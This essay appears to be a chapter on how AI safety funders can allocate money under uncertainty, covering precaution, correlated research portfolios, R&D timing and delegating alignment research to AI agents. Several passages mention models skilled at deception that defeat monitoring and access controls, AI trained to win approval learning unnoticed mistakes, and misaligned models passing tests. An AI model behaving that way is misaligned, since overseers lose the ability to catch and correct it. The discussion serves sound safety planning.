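*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) uses "fanaticism" for the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of a far greater disaster is worse. Its defenders can point out that anyone who rejects it must be timid in some cases. Tarsney's alternative requires a choice only when one option stochastically dominates another, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. A tiny chance of an astronomical benefit does not dominate a certain, moderate one, so a chooser may decline the gamble.

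The best argument against ignoring small chances in safety funding is that they add up. The $5 million grant to the interpretability team had about a 1 in 3,400 chance of making the difference. Some 200 grants of that size would pay for all the field's work to the end of 2029, which had a 9% chance of success. A funder that ignored any chance below 1 in 1,000 would refuse every grant and so lose the 9% chance of success. Funders should therefore judge small chances for the whole programme. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a related argument by the philosopher Petra Kosonen. She accepts that discounting small probabilities protects against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward, but argues that it does not remove the case for caring about the far future.

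The best argument on the other side is that nobody has evidence for a chance of 1 in 10^20 comparable to the evidence for 1 in 3,400. The 1 in 3,400 estimate came from counting researchers and estimating a problem's difficulty, and it might be wrong by a factor of ten. When the estimate is as small as 1 in 10^20, the result depends almost entirely on how large a value someone assigns to the stakes, and an equally speculative story could give the project a tiny chance of causing extinction. An adviser can reasonably refuse to use such figures without adopting a general rule against small chances.

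The dispute also matters less for choosing among safety plans than for deciding how much to spend on safety. Making a catastrophe a billion times worse multiplies the value of all three of the group's plans by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking could change only if the plans addressed catastrophes of different sizes, such as extinction and a severe but recoverable attack.

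### Precaution when every choice is dangerous

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a society should act against a possible catastrophe before it has proof. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applies it to AI through maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Most experts in one survey gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equivalent. Tokson argues that regulators should not wait for a precise probability when the worst case is that bad.

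Critics answer that caution is also dangerous. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, asks whether slowing AI research would help prevent extinction or would delay great improvements in the lives of millions. Slowing down could even cause a catastrophe. Suppose the adviser adds a fourth state, in which careful developers slow down and a careless one gets ahead. The three plans' chances in that state are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.05. Delay and defences then has the worst minimum, 0.05, and the largest regret, 0.55, so it loses under both maximin and minimax regret, however unlikely the new state is. An adviser who used the pessimistic probabilities and gave the new state a 2% chance would still narrowly prefer delay and defences by expected value, at 0.46 against 0.45.

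When both action and inaction could be catastrophic, a rule without probabilities therefore gives a great deal of power to whoever lists the possible states of the world. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose version of the precautionary principle Sunstein discusses, would count only realistic threats. That excludes far-fetched scenarios, but deciding what is realistic is itself a rough judgement of probability. Sunstein adds that a society facing many catastrophic hazards of unknown probability could spend everything on the first and have nothing left for very bad harms that are 90% likely.

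Some precise versions of the principle also contradict other reasonable rules, as the philosopher Martin Peterson showed. Stewart generalises one of Peterson's results, which concerns a version that requires the chooser to reject whichever plan is more likely to end in catastrophe, and to rule out neither if the chances are equal. Suppose two plans each have a 10% chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to produce new medicines if all goes well. Common sense requires the chooser to pick that one, but this version of the principle rules out neither. A supporter could let other considerations break ties, though Stewart also extends a second of Peterson's results to a version with no rule about ties. Stewart's results also allow for cases where people can't compare the probabilities or the values at stake, so limiting the principle to those cases doesn't avoid the problem.

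These results count against giving catastrophe absolute priority, but not against giving it a lot of weight or against cheap protection. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that comparing the harm of being unprepared with the harm of preparing too early can justify almost any spending if taken far enough. They suggest looking for actions that are useful in many scenarios, such as developing the ability to evaluate AI systems. They would still plan security measures around the earlier plausible dates, because they think being caught unprepared is far worse than building evaluation capacity too soon.

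A funder can also apply precaution to its own grants at little cost. Rathenau Instituut's *Do not only apply precaution afterwards* recommends making risk research a condition of funding, and cites NanoNext, a Dutch nanotechnology programme in which it was compulsory. The group could similarly require each team to pay for an independent attempt to show that its method fails. This would be useful in every state in the table, and the group would not first have to agree on whether slowing AI down is safer than carrying on.

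## Dividing money and people among competing methods

The group of funders in the last section had to choose one plan, but most budgets can be divided. Even an adviser who is sure which method is best should often recommend funding others too.

Suppose four methods each have a 20% chance of working, any one of them would be enough, and the funder can afford all four. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

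1 − 0.8^4 = 0.59

or 59%, about three times the chance of any one method alone.

### Methods that share an assumption

Research methods are rarely independent. Suppose all four work only if future AI systems resemble today's language models, and there is a 50% chance that they will. Each method's overall chance is still 20%, so it must have a 40% chance of working when the assumption holds. The chance that at least one works is now

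0.5 × (1 − 0.6^4) = 0.44

If all four methods rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that at least one method works cannot exceed 50%, so funding more methods of the same kind would help little. If two of the methods relied on that assumption and two on an unrelated one, also with a 50% chance of holding, the chance that at least one works would rise to 54%. An adviser who judged the proposals one at a time would miss this, because sharing an assumption does not make any single proposal look worse.

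The shared assumption also affects which method to add next. A fifth method that relies on it and also has a 20% chance of working would raise the chance that at least one method works from 44% to 46%, while an independent method with only a 10% chance would raise it to 49%. The adviser can look for independent methods by grouping applicants according to the assumption their method can't work without.

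### Splitting a budget when benefits add

Methods against different dangers, or different parts of one danger, have benefits that add up. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic formula then gives a simple rule for dividing the money. As before, p is the chance that a problem is solvable, z the total spent on it, and x and y the limits of what a solution might cost. With V for the value of success and L for the width of that range, ln(y/x), the expected benefit of a method is

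V × p × ln(z/x) / L

and one more dollar adds V × p / (z × L). If a dollar adds more in one method than in another, moving money between them raises the total. At the best split, a dollar therefore adds the same amount everywhere, which requires that

spending on each method is proportional to V × p / L

Here is the calculation for three of the foundation's applicants, with invented inputs.

| Method | V | p | Possible cost of a solution | L | V × p / L | Share |
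|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception | 10 | 0.6 | $1 million to $10 billion | 9.2 | 0.65 | 37% |
| Training on reasons | 5 | 0.7 | $1 million to $1 billion | 6.9 | 0.51 | 29% |
| Filtering biology | 3 | 0.9 | $1 million to $100 million | 4.6 | 0.59 | 34% |

The deception detector is worth more than three times as much as the filter but gets only slightly more money. Each doubling of spending raises the filter's chance of success by about 14 percentage points and the detector's by about 5, because the range of possible costs is much wider for the detector.

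If total spending is $100 million, this split has an expected benefit of 6.1 on the table's scale. An equal three-way split would also yield 6.1, to one decimal place, while giving everything to the detector would yield 3.0. The exact shares therefore matter much less than making sure that no good method gets almost nothing, which is reassuring because V, p and L are all guesses.

The shares apply to total spending by all funders. Suppose other funders will spend $50 million on the detector, $28 million on training and $12 million on the filter, and the foundation has the remaining $10 million. It should give all of it to the filter, which is furthest below its share. A small funder can therefore do the most to keep overall spending varied by concentrating its own money on one method.

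Dividing people is harder than dividing money, because a specialist in interpretability can't become a mathematician when the funder changes how it divides the money. If researchers for one method are scarce and cost twice as much, the rule still gives that method the same share of the money, which pays for half as many people. If nobody suitable can be hired at any price, the money should go elsewhere until someone can.

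### When benefits do not add

Sometimes one success is enough. For example, better training and better monitoring might each prevent the same kind of sabotage, so the second success would add little. In other cases, several methods must work together. A deception detector is of limited use if nobody can remove the deception it finds.

Suppose a budget of $100 million is to be split between two methods, each of which could cost between $1 million and $1 billion to solve. The stronger method has an 80% chance of being solvable, and the weaker has a 40% chance.

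| How the benefits combine | Stronger method | Weaker method |
|---|---|---|
| They add, with equal values | $67 million | $33 million |
| One success is enough | $77 million | $23 million |
| Both must work | $50 million | $50 million |

When one success is enough, a dollar spent on either method makes a difference only if the other fails. The weaker method fails more often, so money for the stronger one makes a difference more often and its share rises. The weaker method is still worth funding, because splitting the money this way gives a 59% chance of at least one success, compared with 53% if the stronger method gets everything.

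When both methods must work, the adviser multiplies their chances of success. Each method's p and L scale the product equally under any split, so they don't affect which split is best. The funder should divide the money equally, even though one method is twice as likely to be solvable. The chance that both work is only about 10%, so a funder should be wary of plans with many essential parts.

A shared assumption raises the chance of success when every method has to work, because the methods then tend to succeed together. For the four methods in the first example, the chance that all of them work would be 0.16% if they were independent and 1.3% if they shared the assumption.

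### Side by side or one after another

A funder could back several methods at once, or try one and pay for the next only if the first fails. Nelson studied this choice for the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He found the case for parallel projects clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the finished system.

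*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) examines a worked example that Nelson published in 1961, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which engineers know whether the design is good (a 40% chance) or poor. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months.

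| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 51 months |
| 3 | $91 million | 46 months |
| 4 | $96 million | 44 months |

Building two prototypes costs less and takes less time than building one, because with a second the Air Force can often avoid finishing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three is best.

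Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one at a time, starting another only if the last design is poor. With up to three prototypes, this costs only $80 million on average but takes 66 months. It is therefore the better plan only if each month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million. If the aircraft must be ready within four years, three parallel prototypes have a 78% chance of producing a good design in time, compared with 40% for the sequential plan, because a second prototype would finish too late.

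The atomic bomb programme faced a similar choice. In May 1942 the US authorities were supporting five ways of making the nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they took four into production. Scherer notes that the ranking of the methods by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge looked like one of the two most promising, but it proved intractable and the authorities cancelled its plant within a year. A ranking of AI safety methods made today could easily change as much.

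If there is time to try methods one at a time, *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives a rule for the order. A method's reservation price is the certain reward that would make the funder indifferent between accepting it and trying the method. The funder tries methods in descending order of reservation price, and stops when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every untried method.

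The rule can favour trying a long shot first. In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one. Process alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. At 10% interest per period, the expected value after costs is 55.5 for alpha alone and 19.7 for omega alone. But if the company can try the other process afterwards, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9. Omega is the better start because the company avoids paying for alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if it fails.

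When all the options would be equally valuable if they succeeded, the rule is to try the one with the highest chance of success per dollar first. A $1 million project with a 5% chance of success comes before a $5 million project with a 15% chance.

Weitzman lists what his model omits, including correlated results, parallel work and a binding time limit, all of which are present in safety research. If the company had only two periods, starting with omega would leave no time for alpha, and alpha would be a much better choice. The rule is most useful for deciding the order of cheap pilots that finish well before the deadline.

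### Returning to an abandoned approach

Both Nelson and Weitzman assume a test shows how good an option is. In research, failure may mean the approach is bad, or that the problem is hard and needs more time. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) works out what to do when nobody can tell which explanation is right.

In Wu's model, a researcher can think of a new approach at any time for a fixed cost. Each approach is either sound or flawed. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a sound one succeeds at a random time, which tends to come sooner if the problem is easy. If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to give each approach the same amount of work and then abandon it for good. If the difficulty is unknown, the best policy is to go back to earlier approaches and work longer on each as failures accumulate.

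In one of Wu's examples, converted to months, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach takes six months on average to succeed if the problem is easy and a year if it is hard. The researcher should spend about 13 months on the first approach, then 13 months on a second. If neither has succeeded by then, the researcher should divide time between them until month 27, and only then start a third.

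Bayes' rule explains the return to the first approach. After the first 13 months, the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 60%, and the chance that the first approach is sound has fallen from 75% to 41%. After the second failure, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%. The chance that the first approach is sound also rises, to 43%, although nobody has worked on it since, because its failure is now more likely to have been due to the difficulty of the problem.

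Because the return in this example lasts less than two months and Wu's model has no deadline, the example doesn't justify keeping every failed programme running, but it does justify paying for good records, reusable code and perhaps one person who could restart the work. For instance, if linear probes also began to fail at detecting deception in stronger models, a funder should become somewhat less confident that sparse autoencoders failed because the idea was bad.

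Wu also considers a researcher who bears the cost of starting new approaches but receives only part of the reward for success. This researcher tries fewer approaches than the funder would like. A safety funder could respond by paying separately for the first few months of a new line of work, when the researcher has to learn unfamiliar methods and has nothing to publish.

### Vaccines in 2020

Governments had to divide money among competing vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme, began in May 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Its chief operating officer later told the Senate that the team had sought two candidates on each of four technologies, so that a problem with safety, efficacy, manufacturing or timing would be less likely to stop the whole effort (Perna, 2021, *On Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*).

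According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US programme of that name backed six COVID-19 vaccine candidates, which used three technologies. By 30 January 2021, five had reached the final phase of trials, and regulators had authorised two for emergency use, from Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech, each with an efficacy of about 95%. GAO counted three authorised by August 2021. US regulators authorised a fourth, from Novavax, in July 2022, and European regulators had approved the other two by the end of that year.

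This record makes the programme look more cautious than it needed to be, but the odds seemed much worse at the time. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, modelled how many candidates a government should back. Their *Online Appendix Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) shows how they handled correlation. A candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels: vaccines in general, the technology, the subtype of that technology, and the candidate itself. In August 2020 the chances for a viral-vector vaccine in final trials were

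0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.29

An mRNA vaccine had only a 60% chance of success at the second level, because regulators had never approved one for people, so its overall chance of success was 22%. Yet the first two vaccines to succeed in the US both used mRNA.

By the same figures, a mix of vaccine types would have had a better chance of producing at least one success. Six viral-vector vaccines of one subtype, all in final trials, would have had a 57% chance. Two viral-vector, two protein and two mRNA vaccines, each pair of one subtype, would have had a 74% chance, even though the mRNA vaccines were individually less likely to succeed.

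Ahuja and colleagues had recommended investing even more than governments did. They acknowledge that so many vaccines may have succeeded by luck, or that they may have misjudged the candidates' chances of success or the correlation between them, and one pandemic isn't enough to tell which. Backing several candidates was still cheap compared with the cost of delay. They estimate that the extra manufacturing capacity they recommended would have been worth $1.14 trillion to the world, because vaccination would have finished eight months sooner.

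The vaccine programme could rely on large trials, which show fairly clearly whether a vaccine prevents disease. Safety funders have no comparable trial for methods meant to control future AI systems, but they could copy another part of the programme. Perna reports that all the companies agreed to common trial endpoints and shared data, which made their vaccines easier to compare. A safety funder could likewise require every team working on the same danger to use one set of held-out tests.

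### Portfolios proposed for AI safety

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, proposed spreading research across different assumptions, the most important being how closely future AI would resemble current systems. If the resemblance is close, experiments on current systems are useful. If not, researchers need more theory or different designs. Krakovna valued MIRI's controversial theoretical work partly because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. The neglected possibilities included AI systems built from separate modules and systems that only moderately resemble current ones.

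This is the right way to reduce correlation, but a funder still needs the allocation rule to decide how much to spend on each assumption, because p includes the chance that the assumption holds. Language models have become far more capable in the nine years since 2017, so an adviser should probably give less weight to very different designs now than then, though still some.

*Core Views on AI Safety* (Anthropic, 2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult the problem might be. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely enough to align advanced AI, and misuse and wider social effects become the main concerns. In the intermediate scenario, alignment is solvable but requires a lot of scientific work, so alignment research has the most value. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment may be impossible, and the most useful research produces evidence of this in time to stop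 dangerous development. These scenarios correspond closely to the three states in the last section's table. A funder can use them to check that its spending would produce something worthwhile in each case.

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach, by Shah and colleagues, has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, then use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if training fails. Suppose the first line fails 30% of the time and the second fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 6% of the time. If there is a 5% chance of a model so good at deception that it defeats both, and each line's overall failure rate stays the same, both fail about 9% of the time. The plan also assumes that AI development continues within the current paradigm, so it needs other people's theoretical work as insurance against a change of paradigm.

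Expert surveys can supply some of the inputs to the allocation rule. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published a survey in which 53 specialists rated 105 research areas for importance and tractability. Tests for dangerous capabilities and the oversight of AI agents were among the highest rated. The two ratings roughly correspond to V and p/L, so a funder could start from them. The funder would still need to know how much others already spend on each area and which areas would fail together, since the ten highest-rated areas could all rely on one assumption.

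### Where the effort goes now

Most effort seems to go to ordinary training. In its 2025 review, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff were working on it. The other 2025 count put the whole field at about 600 people, so the two must define the field differently. Ordinary training has about 45% of the total if the two counts don't overlap, and more than 80% if the 600 include all of the 500.

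Arb Research also labels each line of work by how badly the work assumes AI systems will behave. Ordinary training, output filters and training-data filtering target the average case, while AI control and reverse-engineering models target the worst case. By this measure, much of the field's effort would lose its value at once if models turned out to be good at deception.

Ordinary training could still reasonably receive a large share of the money and people, since it has clearly worked best so far. But AI companies would pay for most of it anyway, because customers want models that follow instructions. An outside funder should therefore account for that spending before deciding where to give, and will usually find the largest funding gaps among methods meant for more pessimistic cases.

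Competition also tends to make teams choose similar projects. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) explain in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that society benefits whichever team solves a problem, but each team wants to be the one that does. Suppose one team is using a method with a 30% chance of success. If a second team copies it, both succeed or fail together and are equally likely to win the credit, so the second team has a 15% chance of winning it. If the second team instead tries an independent method with a 15% chance of success, its chance of winning the credit is about 13%, since the first team might also succeed. The second team therefore copies, although the independent method would have raised the chance that somebody solves the problem from 30% to about 40%.

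Something like this may be happening in interpretability, where the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards work with quick, measurable results. Each may be right, but together they leave more of the slower work for a funder to support elsewhere.

### Methods that need a minimum scale

The main objection to spreading money across methods is that each may get too little. Interpretability researchers may need a large model and the engineers to run it before they can learn anything useful, and four teams that each have a quarter of the necessary budget could all fail. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that a single project is best when the advantages of scale outweigh those of variety.

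Suppose each method has no chance of working on less than $20 million, a 20% chance at $20 million, and 8 percentage points more each time its budget doubles. The table shows the chance that at least one method works if the methods succeed or fail independently and split the money equally.

| Total budget | One method | Two methods | Four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 20% | 0% | 0% |
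| $40 million | 28% | 36% | 0% |
| $80 million | 36% | 48% | 59% |

The objection is correct for a budget of $20 million, because any split would leave every method below the minimum. With more money, the best plan is to fund as many methods as can reach the minimum. Spending $80 million on one method would be better than splitting it among four only if quadrupling that method's budget raised its chance of success from 20% to more than 59%. Some methods may benefit that much, but an applicant who says so should be able to explain what the extra money would make possible.

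The minimum applies to a method's total support, so a funder with $5 million can help a $20 million project if others pay the rest. Funders who divide their money without talking to each other could leave several projects just short of their minimums. They could avoid this by making each grant conditional on the project reaching its minimum and by agreeing in advance which project to drop if there isn't enough money for all.

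The minimum investment a method needs is also usually lower at the start. Nelson recommended parallel work mainly in the early, cheaper stages of development, and AI agents now make many small experiments cheaper still. A funder with $40 million could spend $4 million on eight pilots and keep $36 million for the one that does best. That could work better than choosing one method immediately or giving eight teams $5 million each, if the pilots finish early enough to leave time for the full project.

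## Deciding what to research now and what to leave for later

A funder that pays for pilots and holds back the rest of its money has chosen to leave some research for later. It faces the same choice about whole projects. Better tools may make a project cheap in two years, but the deadline may come before then.

### Reasons to start early and reasons to wait

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord listed five considerations about when to work on reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

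The only consideration that favours waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer, and then finds that a different danger was more pressing, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

The other four favour starting early. Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is going in the right direction, and earlier corrections are worth more. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree or better management. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast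 may lose its values or collapse. Serial depth is the number of stages that must be done one after another. Ord was least certain about this, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. Such research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth might be worth ten times as much. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was real, or would win the field academic respect and supporters.

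That advice relied on having a lot of time. Ord cited a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 (2050 for the most eminent), which left 25 to 35 years. Technical AI safety has recently grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, a field takes 24 years to grow a hundredfold and grows only 1.8-fold in three. Recruitment can still be worthwhile if it is quick. A researcher who gives up three months to train a newcomer increases the total work done if the newcomer then does more than three months of equally useful work before the deadline. Nearsightedness also matters less now, because researchers can experiment on models that probably resemble the dangerous ones. Serial depth matters more, because there may be only a couple of years left.

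### Preparing for early and for late arrival

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to do research early. If powerful AI arrives soon, only the people working now can prepare for it. The field will also have done less work in total by then, so each extra piece of work adds more.

He compared safety work for two cases, one where human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one where it arrives 20 to 70 years away. In his direct model, extra work now does not change how much anyone else does. The value of work on the early case relative to the late case is then the product of three ratios. Early arrival looked only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. Work done now would be 1.5 times as well aimed if AI came early, because people can see the near future better. And the late case would eventually receive 10 times as much work. So

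direct model: 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

and work on the early case is worth about three times as much. In his growth model, work attracts more work. The only other ratio is then how much people have already done on each case, which was 3 times as much for the late one:

growth model: 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Now the late case is worth about one and a half times as much as the early one.

The models differ in whether they assume an extra unit of work attracts more work. Suppose researchers have done 10 units on the early case and 30 on the late one, and that the totals will be 100 and 1,000 by the time AI arrives. In the direct model, the extra unit attracts no further work, so it raises the final total by 1% in the early case and 0.1% in the late case. In the growth model, work attracts more work at a steady rate, so the extra unit raises both today's total and the final total by 10% in the early case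 and 3.3% in the late case. Because returns are roughly logarithmic, the benefit depends on the percentage increase. The early case therefore has a tenfold advantage in the direct model and a threefold one in the growth model.

These inputs are medians of five to eight guesses by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2015. The guesses varied so much that combining the most extreme ones gives anything from 0.12 to 153 in the direct model and from 0.17 to 17 in the growth model. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the models and drew only the weak conclusion that the early case deserved more attention than it was getting.

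The formulas are still useful with newer inputs. Suppose early arrival means the end of 2029 and late arrival means 2038. If the field keeps growing by 21% a year, it will have done about 7,000 researcher-years of work by the early date and 41,000 by the late one, a ratio of about 6. If the work is equally well aimed in both cases, preparing for early arrival is the better choice under the direct model whenever the chance of early arrival is above 1 in 7, or 14%. In the growth model the threshold is 50%, because both cases draw on the same past work. An adviser whose estimate falls between 14% and 50% can aim experiments at early arrival and recruitment at late arrival, since the direct model fits experiments fairly well and the growth model fits recruitment fairly well.

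### Planning with a wide range of dates

Ord returned to timing in March 2026 with Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He argues that planners should prepare for a wide range of dates instead of asking whether AI will come soon or late. His own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away.

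Giving a single year would hide most of the uncertainty. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, well known for expecting advanced AI early, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly everything, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then.

Forecasts from 2026 differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers that a panel of specialists gave in April and May. *Shrinking AGI timelines* (80,000 Hours) reports the average view on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, which assume that developers do not deliberately slow down.

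| Forecast | What has to arrive | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats nearly all professionals at desk work, at no more than five times their cost | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, on a four-part definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over the world if misaligned | 10% within three years, 50% by 2038 |
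| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread, but not most of it. Recent experience counts against the later dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. The spring panel also underestimated it. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

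The earliest dates have a weakness too, because they rely heavily on one piece of evidence, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. As Lifland and colleagues summarise it, Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Forecasts have changed quickly and could change again. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models had given such an acceleration less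 than a 4% chance of happening by November.

An adviser in December 2026 should therefore expect AI earlier than Ord did in March, without dropping the later dates. Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years to write and have an effect. He saw a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would come first, so the book kept 80% of its value. Suppose the adviser gives equal weight to Ord's forecast and to a much shorter one, with an 80% chance of arrival within five years. The chance that a five-year project finishes in time is then

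0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

so the project is worth funding if it would do more than twice as much good as a quick one. Some slow projects pass that test easily, because their results compound. Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. New research fields have grown in a similar way.

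Ord thinks that governments and academics prepare too little for the possibility that advanced AI arrives early, while people who already work on AI risk may focus on that possibility too heavily. He seems right about governments. His worry about specialists has weakened since March, but it still applies to a funder that would refuse every five-year project. Such a funder should mainly avoid slow projects tied to today's companies, politicians or model designs, because if AI arrives late enough for the project to finish, those details may have changed by then.

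### Leaving the research to AI systems

A more radical argument for waiting is that AI systems may soon do much of the safety research themselves. They already do some of it well on problems with a clear score.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

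The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and the people were tuning existing methods. When the researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding data, one worked on both and the other failed on coding. The researchers then tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it gained only half a point, which could have been chance.

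Chen and colleagues set AI agents to fixing alignment failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human proposal. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their proposals and each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 also brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, close to the released version's audit score, using only about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples. This matters because the plan to delegate alignment research to AI requires each generation to help align a stronger one.

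Using many agents may bring less variety than a funder would expect. When agents proposed methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique. Wen and colleagues found that agents left to themselves soon converged on a few approaches, and that giving each a different direction led to faster progress and better results. Chen's team tried something similar without benefit, so it isn't clear how a funder should keep agents from all pursuing the same approach.

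The cost of AI research agents is easy to understate. Chen's hourly figures implied a 37-fold saving over human researchers, but they included only the cost of using the model. Wen's agents cost $22 an hour with computing included. That reduces the saving to about sevenfold, though human researchers also need computing for their experiments.

Even a very large drop in the cost of research doesn't settle whether to wait, because everyone else benefits from it too, and the grant's effect is roughly proportional to its share of all the research the field does. Suppose that in a year AI makes research ten times cheaper. The foundation's $5 million would buy 20 researcher-years now or 200 then. If the danger arrives before the cheaper research can help, the field will have done 5,000 researcher-years of work. If it arrives later, AI will have raised that total to 50,000.

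| | Danger arrives early | Danger arrives late | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 0.40% | 0.04% | 0.22% |
| Wait a year | 0 | 0.40% | 0.20% |

The tenfold saving is almost exactly cancelled. With a 30% chance of early arrival, waiting is nearly twice as good as spending now, and with a 70% chance, it is less than half as good.

The plan to delegate also assumes a period when AI can do expert safety research but is not yet dangerous. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts there will be one. He argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that AI abilities improve unevenly, with no single moment when general AI arrives. He expects that by the time an AI is a superhuman safety researcher, people will already be using AI widely in work where mistakes could do enormous harm. The evidence from Anthropic supports him, since its models speed up AI research while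 their alignment still fails in important ways. But such a period does seem to exist for particular tasks. Chen's agents could already fix failures that benchmarks measure, and a funder can use them for that without waiting for general AI.

Barak also argues that safety will come from many layers of protection rather than from one brilliant idea, and that some layers have to be in place before anyone can use later discoveries. Finding software flaws faster helps little if nobody has built a secure way to send out fixes. Adoption also takes time. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that data are genuine, was weak, but many systems still used it in 2020. He recommends that developers always spend a fixed, sufficiently large share of their computing power on safety, instead of planning to turn to it later.

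### Trusting an AI researcher

A funder that delegates research also has to decide whether to believe the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree whether the answer is right, from fuzzy ones, such as judging what an experiment implies. Capability researchers can usually measure directly what they want to improve. Safety researchers can't release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they test something else and judge how much the result means. If people judge such things badly, training an AI to win their approval will teach it to make mistakes they don't notice.

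Combining the evidence is also a fuzzy task. Tests designed by copies of one model could easily miss the same problems, so a misaligned model that passes one may well pass them all.

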